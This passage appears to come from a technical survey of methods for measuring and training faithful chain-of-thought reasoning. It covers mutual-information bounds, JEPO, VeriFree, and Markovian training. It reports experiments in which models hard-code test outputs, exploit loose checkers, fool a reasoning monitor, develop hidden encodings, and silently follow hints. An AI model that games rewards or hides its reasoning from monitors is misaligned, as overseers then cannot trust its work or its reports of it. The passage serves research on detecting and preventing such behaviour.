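Always picking the better text gives a worse bound than picking it half the time, because the model seldom writes that text and the mismatch lowers the bound. With its sign reversed, the ELBO resembles the two-part sum used earlier to define a simple and informative explanation, with one term for the answer and a penalty for texts that the model would not normally write. But here the answer's term is still conditioned on the question.

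### The Barber–Agakov bound

This bound, named after David Barber and Felix Agakov, replaces the unknown p(A | R) with any predictor π that reads only the text:

H(A) + E[log π(A | R)] ≤ I(R; A)

The proof uses the identity I(R; A) = H(A) + E[log p(A | R)]. Replacing p with π lowers the expectation by exactly E[D(p(A | R) ‖ π(A | R))].

The witness's note about the coin, which is right nine times in ten, carries 0.531 bits of information. A predictor that gives the reported face a probability of 90% gets a bound equal to that value. With a probability of 99% the bound falls to 0.323 bits, and with 99.9% it falls to 0.002, because the predictor is penalized heavily when the note is wrong. A low bound can therefore mean that the text is uninformative or that the predictor is badly calibrated.

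If A is a reference answer from a dataset, H(A) is fixed, so raising E[log π(A | R)] raises the lower bound on the mutual information between A and R. If A is the model's own answer, H(A) can change during training. For example, a model that answers yes to every question can reach the maximum E[log π(A | R)] of 0 because its answers are perfectly predictable, but H(A) is then also 0, so R carries no information about A.

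### The group estimate

To estimate I(A; R | Q), one can sample K texts for the same question, let the model answer after each, and compare how well each answer fits its own text with how well it fits the others. For answer Aᵢ, which followed text Rᵢ, the estimate is

Îᵢ = ln p(Aᵢ | Q, Rᵢ) − ln [ (1/K) Σₖ p(Aᵢ | Q, Rₖ) ]

The average in brackets includes the term for Rᵢ itself, so it is at least p(Aᵢ | Q, Rᵢ)/K. The estimate therefore can't exceed ln K. Anwar and colleagues use K = 16, so their limit is 2.77 nats.

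If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 in its reasoning and repeats it as its answer, the true information is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, but the estimate with 16 texts averages about 2.76. The estimate is also somewhat low when the true value is far below the limit. For a model that picks heads or tails and repeats it, the true value is 0.69 nats, and the estimate with 16 texts averages about 0.66. With two texts it averages 0.35, because half of the groups contain the same choice twice and give an estimate of zero. In general, the estimate's average shortfall is the average KL divergence from the group's mixture of answer probabilities to p(A | Q).

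### Training on the reference answer's probability

The usual way to train reasoning models is to sample a reasoning text and an answer, then give a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This works for short mathematical answers but not for proofs or essay-length answers, which a simple program can't check. Several methods avoid checking answers by sampling only the reasoning text, appending a reference answer A* from the dataset, and basing the reward on the probability the model assigns to A*. In all of these methods, the model still sees the question when it predicts the answer.

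| Method | What it maximises | Who writes the texts |
|---|---|---|
| JEPO, one text | E[log p(A*\|Q,R)] | The model |
| JEPO, n texts | E[log of the average p(A*\|Q,R)] | The model |
| VeriFree | E[p(A*\|Q,R)] | The model |
| RAVR, Variational Reasoning | The full ELBO | A writer that has seen A* |

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced JEPO. Its simplest form is the ELBO with q set to the model's own distribution of texts, so the cost of departing from that distribution is zero. In the multiplication example, this is the first row of the table, with a slack of 0.516 nats. Each training step does two things:

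1. It makes a text more probable if log p(A* | Q, R) is higher for that text than for the other texts sampled for the question, and less probable if it is lower.
2. It makes the reference answer more probable after each sampled text, as in ordinary supervised training.

Taking the logarithm after averaging over n texts gives a tighter bound. In the example, the bound rises from −1.863 with one text to −1.700 with two and −1.451 with eight, closer to the true value of −1.347. Tang and colleagues found that this generally worked better, although the updates become noisier as n grows.

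The tighter bound is not necessarily better for explanation. Suppose "let me estimate" became useless, and the probability of 408 after it fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The one-text bound would drop from −1.86 to −5.55, but log p(A | Q) would drop only from −1.35 to −1.71, because the model could still reach the answer through the other text. The one-text bound is sensitive to what a typical text conveys, while log p(A | Q), which it approximates, mostly reflects how often the model gets the answer.

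On mathematics problems with checkable answers, JEPO did as well as training with a checker. On a larger collection where only some answers are checkable, it did better than training with a checker on a more lenient test of whether answers match, because it could learn from all the data. On proofs, it assigned higher probability to the reference proof than supervised training did. This last measure is nearly the same as the training objective, and it doesn't show that the model's own proofs were more often valid.

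Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, drop the logarithm. If exactly one string counts as correct, then after a given text the expected 0-or-1 reward is

Σ p(a | Q, R) × [1 if a = A*, otherwise 0] = p(A* | Q, R)

VeriFree uses this probability, p(A* | Q, R), as the reward. On average this has the same effect as using a checker, but with less noise, because the reward no longer depends on which answer the model happened to sample. VeriFree also needs no bound, because p(A* | Q) is the average of p(A* | Q, R) over reasoning texts, and sampling texts gives an unbiased estimate of that average, though not of its logarithm.

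Because of the logarithm, JEPO also puts far more weight on difficult questions than VeriFree does. VeriFree rewards raising the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. In JEPO, the first gain is 0.69 nats and the second is 0.02.

On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a language model as the checker. The assumption that only one string is correct is often false, since 8/5 and 1.6 are the same number. If the reference answer is 8/5 and a good text leads the model to write 1.6 with probability 0.9, that text gets a reward of at most 0.1. Zhou and colleagues report that one reference answer still provides enough signal to learn from.

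They also suggest a reason why JEPO might harm reasoning. Suppose a text ends "resulting in a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. JEPO's supervised step still trains the model to answer 6, with the same weight as after a good text. VeriFree multiplies that step by p(A* | Q, R), so a text that points to 7 gets little weight. The experiments with small transformers described earlier make this hypothesis plausible, because those models learned to ignore their written steps from the same kind of example, a wrong step followed by the right answer. Zhou and colleagues also cite an early version of JEPO as consistently worse than training with a checker, whereas Tang and colleagues report parity.

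LaTRO, a related method, subtracts log [p(R | Q) / p₀(R | Q)] from JEPO's reward, where p₀ is a frozen reference model. This lowers the reward for a text that is more probable under the trained model than under the frozen one.

RAVR and Variational Reasoning, both from 2025, train a distribution q(R | Q, A*) that generates the text using the reference answer as well as the question. In the multiplication example, an ideal q would generate the steps 69% of the time instead of 20%. Using the answer helps most on questions that the model would almost never solve unaided, and both projects reported gains in accuracy. Tang and colleagues avoid a separate q because training one can take a lot of compute.

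The exact posterior only reweights texts that the model would write from the question alone, favouring those that lead to the answer. Reasoning drawn from it therefore isn't post-hoc, even though it is written with the answer in view. A learned q only approximates this posterior, so it could produce persuasive arguments that the model would never have found without the answer. Training would then teach the model to imitate them.

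### High scores for an idle text

All these methods reward the model for predicting A* from the question and the text together. By the argument behind the Barber–Agakov bound, a predictor that sees both gives

H(A*) + E[log p(A* | Q, R)] ≤ I(Q, R; A*) = I(Q; A*) + I(A*; R | Q)

A high score can therefore come entirely from I(Q; A*), which has nothing to do with the text. Compare the working for a multiplication with the idle text "let me think", for models with different abilities:

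| Model | p(A*\|Q, idle text) | p(A*\|Q, working) | VeriFree's advantage for working | JEPO's advantage, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't multiply internally | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| Sometimes can | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| Can | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the idle text gets the same high reward as the working. These methods compare texts written for the same question, so the reward favours neither and stops influencing what the model writes. Any other pressure, such as a length penalty, can then determine the choice. The supervised step can also move a model down the table, since it raises the answer's probability after whatever text the model wrote.

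A tight bound does not show that the model uses its text. Tang and colleagues note that the one-text bound is tight if every text gives the reference answer the same probability. A model that ignores its text meets this condition.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

VeriFree's reward matches a checker's on average, so evidence about ordinary training with a checker is relevant to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 puzzle, algorithm and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They tracked two measures.

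**Causal importance of reasoning (CIR)** cuts the text after each token k and records the probability pₖ of the model's eventual answer. With T tokens in total,

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. CIR is 0 if the answer's probability stays at 0.9 throughout, and about 0.27 bits if it jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through.

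**Sufficiency of reasoning (SR)** compares two replies from GPT-4o-mini, one given the text with the question and one given the text alone. Explicit statements of the answer are first removed from the text. The text scores 1 if the replies agree. Despite its name, SR is closer to completeness as defined here, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the text.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answers on those tasks were largely fixed before it wrote its reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In an extreme case, a Llama model of similar size was trained on a number-placement puzzle, and by the end its entire reasoning text was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

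Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. The reasoning version was about 5 points less accurate than the direct one on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate where at least one measure was high. This supports the explanation that the reasoning texts became idle on tasks that didn't require them.

On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, however, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. CIR can also miss a model's reliance on its text. It is near 0 for the model described earlier that can multiply internally but copies any product it finds in its text, because measuring CIR involves only cutting the text, not changing its contents.

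The study tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few reasoning texts from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, 64 such texts brought CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. The second was to add either CIR or SR to the reward, which generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

A text can score well on these rewards without explaining the answer. It can pass the SR test by restating the question, so Yu and colleagues also scored the texts after removing paraphrases of the question, and still found gains. For CIR, a model could write 99 tokens of filler and then the answer. If its probability for the answer stayed at 0.1 until the last token and then rose to 0.9, this text would score 0.53, twice as much as the text that reached the answer halfway. The trained models don't seem to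 have learned to do this, since their texts contained more concrete steps and calculations than before training.

### Rewarding mutual information

Anwar and colleagues use the group estimate itself as a reward:

total reward = task reward + min(aÎ, b)

The method divides Î by output length so that long outputs have no advantage. The constant a sets the strength of the incentive, and b limits it. For programming, a = 20 and b = 0.5, so the reward stops growing once the estimate reaches 0.025 nats per token. The method needs no labels and no decision about which kinds of misconduct to look for.

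They tested it on three tasks that each had a loophole:

- **Programming.** The model saw two tests for each short Python problem and could hard-code their answers. A hidden third test detected this.
- **Mathematics.** This was the task described earlier, with a checker that accepted any negative number.
- **Formalisation.** The model translated theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The reward depended only on whether the result compiled, so an empty statement that is trivially true would pass.

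In some runs, the model also earned a reward for convincing a monitor that it wasn't cheating. The monitor read the reasoning but not the output. The table shows results at the end of training. All figures except the estimate are percentages. The last column, calculated from the cheating rates, is the accuracy of a monitor that always guesses the more common case.

| Task and reward | Estimate, in nats | Cheating | Truly correct | Monitor's accuracy | Constant guess |
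|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: task only | 0.002 | 95.7 | 3.3 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| + convincing the monitor | 0.004 | 72.0 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 72.0 |
| + mutual information | 0.030 | 11.9 | 71.2 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics: task only | −0.116 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 31.9 | 99.1 |
| + convincing the monitor | −0.160 | 96.9 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 96.9 |
| + mutual information | 0.069 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 94.3 | 98.7 |
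| Formalisation: task only | 0.019 | 85.1 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 85.1 |
| + convincing the monitor | 0.023 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 98.4 |
| + mutual information | 0.059 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 51.2 | 74.3 |

The reduction in cheating is large, and it also occurred on the formalisation task with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where cheating fell from 83% to 18%. This is probably because many loopholes allow the same output whatever the reasoning. If a model answers −1 after every text, each answer is as likely given the other texts as given its own, so the estimate is zero. However, the reward would not discourage a model that openly planned a different negative number in each text.

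The evidence that the reward makes cheating easier to detect is weaker. With the mutual-information reward, the monitor beat a constant guess by less than one point on programming and did worse than a constant guess on the other two tasks. Its accuracy rose mostly because there was less cheating to find. Other scores do suggest that the reasoning improved. A language model rated how completely the reasoning covered what was needed for the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. On programming, the average rose from 0.8 with the task reward alone to 2.6 with all three rewards.

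The mutual information estimate doesn't reliably track the monitor's accuracy. On formalisation, the estimate was 0.019 both for a model trained on the faulty reward and for one trained on a correct reward, but the monitor's accuracy was 16% for the first and 79% for the second. Anwar and colleagues write that pressure from the monitor lowered the mutual information on all three tasks, but their final figures show a slight rise on two of them.

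The negative averages on mathematics are also odd, because with exact probabilities the average of Î over a group is a KL divergence and can't be negative in expectation. Dividing each value by the length of its output breaks this guarantee, because short outputs then count for more. So the quantity used in training is not quite the bound the paper proves.

### If training only adds content

As shown earlier, a positive I(A; R | Q) doesn't guarantee that a monitor can predict a particular property Y of the output. Anwar and colleagues link higher mutual information to easier monitoring by assuming that training keeps the old text R₀ and adds new content W, so that the new text is R₁ = (R₀, W). Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, and therefore

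H(Y | Q, R₁) ≤ H(Y | Q, R₀)

for every property Y of the output. If I(A; R | Q) has increased, at least one yes-or-no property must also have become strictly easier for an ideal monitor to predict.

The proof is correct, but nothing ensures that training satisfies the assumption, as the paper acknowledges. In the earlier example of a model writing a program, training might replace a text that reveals only the hard-coding (1 bit) with one that reveals only two harmless choices, such as whether to use a loop or recursion and what to name a variable (2 bits). I(A; R | Q) would double, while the information about cheating would fall to zero. Even when the assumption holds, the property that becomes easier to predict could be one nobody cares about.

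Optimizing the reward too hard can also ruin the output. When Anwar and colleagues set the limit b too high for a 3-billion-parameter model, the model often stopped producing even hard-coded programs and instead wrote degenerate outputs that scored well on mutual information.

### Copying the output into the text

A text that contains the whole output makes that output easy to predict, but the group estimate rewards this only if the outputs differ. If all 16 texts and all 16 answers for 17 × 24 contain 408, the estimate is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. If each of the 16 texts contains a different long output, the estimate before dividing by length can approach the maximum of 2.77 nats. Copying should therefore increase the reward most when outputs are long and varied.

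The measurements only partly fit this. On formalisation, 53% of texts contained the complete output, compared with none for a model trained on the correct reward. On programming, where outputs are also long, no texts contained it. On mathematics, 76% did, slightly below the 84% for a model trained on the correct reward. Both shares are high because a derivation normally states its result.

Anwar and colleagues interpret the copies in the formalisation task as drafts. The copies typically began a little over halfway through the text, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of texts, compared with 0.5% under the correct reward. Deleting every copied passage changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the monitor's results. Recalculating the mutual information without the copies would test more directly whether they account for the higher estimate.

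In another experiment, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on GPQA and varied the prompt's description of the reward. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of texts stated the answer at least twice. The share was 55.1% with a prompt mentioning that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and 26.0% with a prompt describing the estimator and how to exploit it. In one text, the model wrote that an answer "yields high MI". The mutual information estimate rose only from 0.051 with the ordinary prompt to 0.064 with the second and 0.058 with the third, probably because repeating a short answer has little effect on the estimate when other texts lead to the same answer.

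### Texts that only the model can read

The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code earns as much reward as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for reaching the right answer while making a monitor predict a wrong one. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out of its text and did them internally. The monitor rejected nearly all its texts, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

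They then added the mutual-information reward and ran the training five times. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved the equations in full, readable steps. In three, it left out fewer steps but sometimes wrote mistakes that it ignored when answering, which misled the monitor. In the remaining run, the monitor was instructed not to reject a text merely for missing steps, and the model developed an extreme form of hidden encoding. That run had by far the highest mutual information of the five, but the model mostly failed to solve the equations.

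Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the estimate with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that text this model can't decode would receive little reward. They did not test this, and they expect it to make estimation and training harder. The other model's errors would also affect the reward, as they do in the Barber–Agakov bound, so a valid argument too difficult for that model could receive as little reward as encoded text.

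## Training a model to answer from its reasoning alone

The likelihood rewards described so far leave the question in view while the model predicts the answer, so a text can score well without contributing anything. Bottleneck training removes the question at that point. The model reads Q and writes R, and then has to answer from R alone:

p(R, A | Q) = u(R | Q) π(A | R)

Viteri and colleagues define this more generally, for a system that receives a series of observations. After each one, an update function u produces a new state, and a predictor π predicts the next observation from that state alone. They call such a system a Markovian language model, named after Markov processes, whose future depends only on their present state. In question answering there are two observations, the question and the answer, and the state between them is the reasoning text.

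Once the question is removed from the model's input, I(Q; A | R) is exactly 0 for the model's own answers, so every reasoning text is complete. Idle texts also stop receiving rewards. If the reasoning is only "let me think", a model without 17 × 24 in its input has no basis for giving 408 a high probability, however well it multiplies internally. But reasoning that consists only of the answer, "408", still receives as much reward as the full working.

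In their conference paper, Viteri and colleagues compare the length limit on the text to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that has to pass its input through a few values and then reconstruct it. The comparison suits their Wikipedia task, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes 50 and then predicts the next 100, but it suits tasks with short answers less well. The limit for GSM8K is 100 tokens, far more than a numerical answer needs, so only the difficulty of the problem stops the model from writing the answer straight away.

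### The reward and the update

The reward for a text compares it with one from a frozen copy of the model:

r(R) = ln π_θ(A* | R) − ln π′(A* | R′)

A* is the reference answer, θ stands for the weights that training changes, π′ is the frozen copy, and R′ is the text that the frozen copy writes for the same question. Because the same weights write the text and predict the answer from it, the gradient has two terms:

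∇E[r(R)] = E[r(R) ∇ ln u_θ(R | Q)] + E[∇ ln π_θ(A* | R)]

The first term makes high-reward texts more probable. The second makes the reference answer more probable after whatever text the model wrote. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no second term because the reward comes from outside the model. The second term resembles JEPO's supervised step, which might teach a model to ignore a wrong text and work from the question. The model can't do that here because the question has been removed. If its text ends in "7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the model can learn to be less sure of what it reads, but it can't work out the correct answer without the question.

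Each training step works as follows:

1. The frozen model writes R′ for a question and scores the reference answer from it.
2. The trained model writes a batch of texts for the same question.
3. The software removes the question, and the trained model scores the reference answer after each text.
4. Subtracting the frozen model's score gives the rewards. The software then standardises them, by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ.
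5. The software adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the loss.

For text i with standardised reward gᵢ, the loss is, up to a constant,

−gᵢ ln u_θ(Rᵢ | Q) − ln π_θ(A* | Rᵢ)/σ + 0.1 D(u_θ ‖ u′)

The last term is the KL divergence between the trained and frozen models' distributions over texts. Training treats σ, the batch's mean and the gᵢ in the first term as constants. If training also differentiated the mean, the second term would cancel out over the batch, because standardised rewards always add up to zero.

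The frozen model's score also cancels when the rewards are standardised. Suppose four texts give the reference answer log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0, and the frozen score is −2.5. The rewards are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, their mean is 1.0, and the standardised values are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. A frozen score of −5 would add 2.5 to every reward and to the mean, so the standardised values would stay the same. R′ is therefore useful for tracking progress but doesn't affect what the model learns. It would matter in a method that compared rewards across questions, since it indicates how hard each question is. Viteri and colleagues also tried replacing the batch's mean with a running average of past rewards, and accuracy fell to zero on two of five tasks.

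### How the loss differs from a description length

If the loss is a cost of encoding, as Viteri and colleagues interpret it, it should resemble the two-part criterion. It does, with some differences:

| Two-part description length | Term in the loss | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Text: E[−log u′(R\|Q)] | 0.1 D(u_θ ‖ u′) | The entropy of the trained model's texts is missing, and the weight is 0.1 |
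| Answer: E[−log π(A*\|R)] | −log π_θ(A*\|R), divided by σ | The predictor changes during training, and the scale changes with each batch |

The missing entropy follows from the definition of KL divergence:

E[−log u′(R | Q)] = D(u_θ ‖ u′) + H(u_θ)

The expectation is over texts from the trained model, and H(u_θ) is their entropy given the question. The code length can be much larger than the KL divergence. If the trained model writes exactly as the frozen one does, at an average of 1 nat per token, a 100-token text has a code length of 100 nats but a KL divergence of 0. The penalty therefore discourages texts that are unusual for the frozen model, but doesn't favour simple texts over complicated ones that are equally usual for it. The token limit keeps the texts short.

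If the weight on the KL term were 1 and there were no division by σ, the objective would be an ELBO:

log Σ u′(R | Q) π_θ(A* | R) ≥ E[log π_θ(A* | R)] − D(u_θ ‖ u′)

The left side is the log-probability of the answer when the frozen model writes the text and the trained model reads it. A weight of 0.1 breaks this inequality. Take the two texts for 17 × 24 from the discussion of the ELBO, where the frozen model writes out the steps 20% of the time. Suppose that with the question removed, the probability of 408 is still 0.9 after the text with the steps and 0.1 after the other. The left side is then −1.347. With a weight of 1, the best policy writes the steps 69% of the time, and the objective also equals −1.347. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy writes the steps almost every time, and the objective is −0.105 − 0.161 = −0.266, which is well above the left side and so is not a lower bound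 on it.

For someone who wants useful texts, writing the steps every time is the better outcome, but it comes with a weaker deterrent against private codes. The KL term does penalize idiosyncratic encodings, as Viteri and colleagues say, but at this weight a gain of one nat on the answer offsets 10 nats of improbable wording. Dividing by σ weakens the penalty further when the texts in a batch lead to similar scores, because the weight relative to a nat of answer probability is 0.1σ, which falls to 0.01 when σ is 0.1. Because the second gradient term also trains the predictor, the model can in principle learn to write and read a code together. This was harder in an earlier version of the method, which kept the predictor frozen.

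### Accuracy with the question hidden

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and the arithmetic task is to add fifteen numbers below 100. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Untrained | Markovian, without the second gradient term | Markovian | Question stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
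| GSM8K | 19.6 | 62.2 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 46.6 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 81.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19.6% to 57.1%, but the untrained figures are a poor baseline. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the untrained model scored 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. *CASE* reports that the same Llama model, without additional training, scored 86.2% on ARC-Challenge when it could see the question and a few worked examples. That is higher than the 79.9% it reached here after training.

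The sample texts suggest that the model improved partly by learning to reach the answer within its 150-token limit. Asked to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model used all its tokens on general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups, while the trained model wrote running totals, from 1 + 47 = 48 up to 761. On a GSM8K problem about the weights of frogs, the untrained model ran out of tokens just after setting up an equation, while the trained model finished the calculation.

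The fairer comparison is with the model that could still see the question. Hiding the question lowered the score by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the drop coming from MMLU and GSM8K. Differences on the other three tasks were within the margin of error. The gap on MMLU is hard to attribute to the size of the bottleneck, because 150 tokens are more than enough for one option letter. Perhaps the model answers some questions better when the question is still available after reasoning, or it had not yet learned to put a definite answer in the text.

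Differences of a few points may also be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, three GSM8K runs with an older form of the method ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%. The second gradient term greatly improved results on arithmetic and MMLU but seemed to worsen them on GSM8K, where the model reached 62.2% without it.

The results also depend on the model. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the arithmetic task. Each training run took about 10 hours, and together they cost about $20,000.

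### Damaging the text

To test whether the model relied on its text, Viteri and colleagues damaged the texts in five ways: deleting tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, and cutting tokens from the start or from the end. They did the same to texts from a second model, which they had trained with the same settings but with the question visible, and which could still see the question during the test. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the Markovian model lost:

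| Task | Deleting tokens | Cutting from the end | Cutting from the start | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.4 | 6.9 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 20.4 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 12.4 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| Arithmetic | −0.3 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

On Wikipedia, Viteri and colleagues compared log-probabilities instead. The Markovian model's extra loss rose from 0.235 nats with 20% of the reasoning text damaged to 0.981 nats with all of it damaged. They conclude that Markovian training makes a model rely more on its reasoning text.

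The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because only one of the two models can see the question. Suppose both models copy their answer from the reasoning text and are right 90% of the time. When the text is destroyed, the model with the question answers it directly and is right 70% of the time, while the model without it has to guess among four options and is right 25% of the time. Accuracy falls by 20 points for the first model and 65 points for the second, even though both used the intact text in the same way.

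The same is true in terms of information. If each model predicted the reference answer as well as possible from what it could see, destroying the text would cost the Markovian model

E[ln p(A* | R)] − E[ln p(A*)] = I(R; A*)

The other model would lose I(A*; R | Q), which is 0 if the text is written from the question alone. The gap would then be I(R; A*), which can't be negative, so the greater fragility is partly a result of how the test is designed.

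Arithmetic gives the fairest comparison because neither model can add fifteen numbers without writing, so seeing the question helps little once the text is damaged. The gap between the models disappears on this task, and both lost about half of their correct answers when 20% of the characters were replaced. The model with the question did slightly worse. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the conflict between correct inputs and garbled sums confused it, but the 1.5-point difference could also be chance. Either way, ordinary training had already made the model depend on its text for this task. A better test for the other tasks would hide the question from both models, or edit a step and check whether each model's answer follows the edit.

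The size of the drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a task requires written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced reasoning texts with filler in several open models. On problems that required combining a sequence of elements from a mathematical group, every model's accuracy fell to the baseline, even for two groups where a transformer could in theory solve the problems without written steps. On a retrieval task, filler lowered the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2 points on short problems and 80 on longer ones.

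The effect of each kind of damage can be more informative than the average effect. On ARC-Challenge, cutting from the start of the text hurt the Markovian model far more than cutting from the end. This would happen if the text began with its answer, because even a small cut from the start would remove the answer, while a cut from the end would leave it intact until the whole text was gone. In that case, the rest of the text is at best a justification after the fact. On GSM8K the pattern is reversed, which fits a calculation that ends with its result.

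Damaging a reasoning text can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't follow the text's argument. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed every letter from mathematical reasoning texts, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. When the remaining lines were also put in random order, accuracy was still 83%. These models apparently used the numbers and symbols without needing the sentences around them. Deleting characters at random would still lower such a model's accuracy, because it would destroy some of the numbers.

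### Other models as readers

If the texts contained a private code, other models should benefit from them less. Viteri and colleagues therefore gave Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 the texts that Llama wrote for GSM8K at successive stages of its training. The probability of the correct answer rose for all three models, as it did for Llama. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than Llama, so Viteri and colleagues argue that it could not decode a sophisticated hidden message. They found a similar result when they had Llama score texts that Mistral had written for the Wikipedia task.

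This is reasonable evidence that the texts carry the answer in a readable form, which is what sufficiency requires for an outside reader. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is readable, because GPT-2 can copy a number that follows "therefore" without using anything before it. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of GSM8K texts that contained the answer word for word rose during training. Repeating the test with the final answer removed from the texts would show whether the steps help too. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work and don't claim full faithfulness.

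### Weakening the direct route during training

Removing the question altogether is a severe restriction, and a model trained this way must also work without it in use. Jia and colleagues tried milder constraints that apply only while training updates the weights. The model still sees the question when it writes and answers, and it earns its rewards in the ordinary way. They tested four methods:

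| Method | What changes during the update | Extra computation for s tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the question | Grows with s² |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens attend to the question, but no learning signal passes back through those links | Grows with s² |
| CoT Gradient | The weights learn only from their use at reasoning tokens | Grows with s |
| FACT | A small worst-case disturbance makes the question's internal values less reliable | Grows with s |

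As a side effect, the update mask changes the probabilities the model computes, so the update is calculated for a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. The gradient mask and CoT Gradient avoid this because they leave every computed value the same and change only what the model learns. In CoT Gradient, an error in the answer can still change how the model processes the reasoning tokens, but it can't directly change how the model processes the question or the answer.

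FACT calculates which direction of change in the question's internal values would increase the loss most, then trains the model with each value shifted by a small fixed amount in that direction. This should reduce performance more when the model draws its answer directly from the question than when it draws it from the reasoning text.

The two masks require a lot of computing resources because they need the full grid of links between tokens, which fast implementations of attention avoid storing. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, as in the arithmetic experiment below, the grid has about a million entries for each attention unit. With a limit of about 11,000 tokens, as in the largest experiment, the grid has 116 times as many, and Jia and colleagues found both masks infeasible at that length.

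In the hinted arithmetic problems described earlier, the hint is a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint, increasingly even when it was wrong, and the model seldom mentioned it. All four methods substantially raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the hint was wrong.

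However, this measure counts any text that contains the hinted number as a mention. The hint is right three-quarters of the time, and in those cases a model that solves the problem properly and writes down its result will also produce that number. Part of the increase may therefore only mean that the model had started to write its answer in the text. The tests that changed the hint's value in the prompt or in the text are better evidence. In those tests, the update mask, the gradient mask and CoT Gradient kept the text's influence on the answer at least roughly equal to the prompt's, while FACT did so less consistently.

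For the second task, Jia and colleagues gave 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models faulty programs to repair. The reward depended on a few visible tests, so the models could pass by writing a table of the expected outputs. With the smaller model, nearly all programs soon passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. None of the methods prevented this. They differed in what the reasoning showed:

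- With ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained the table. In one example it complained repeatedly that the program did not handle empty lists, and the answer was then a table.
- The gradient mask did no better. It may be too narrow, since the model can still see the question, and training can still change how the answer tokens use what they find there.
- With the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, the table often appeared in the reasoning. CoT Gradient was the most consistent.

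A language model judge agreed with this ranking. Still, the paper's examples show a draft of the table under a heading such as "Here is a corrected version", with no admission that it is a trick. The draft helps a monitor that sees only the reasoning, but someone who can also read the finished program would find the same table there.

The last experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to a new situation. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. Acknowledgments of the hints became rarer during ordinary training, while the rate of explicit acknowledgments stayed stable under CoT Gradient. Looser mentions reached about 90% under CoT Gradient, but if these again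 include any text with the hinted number, a model that follows a hint will produce one just by stating its answer. The stable rate of explicit acknowledgments is more convincing, because the model had never seen a hint in training.

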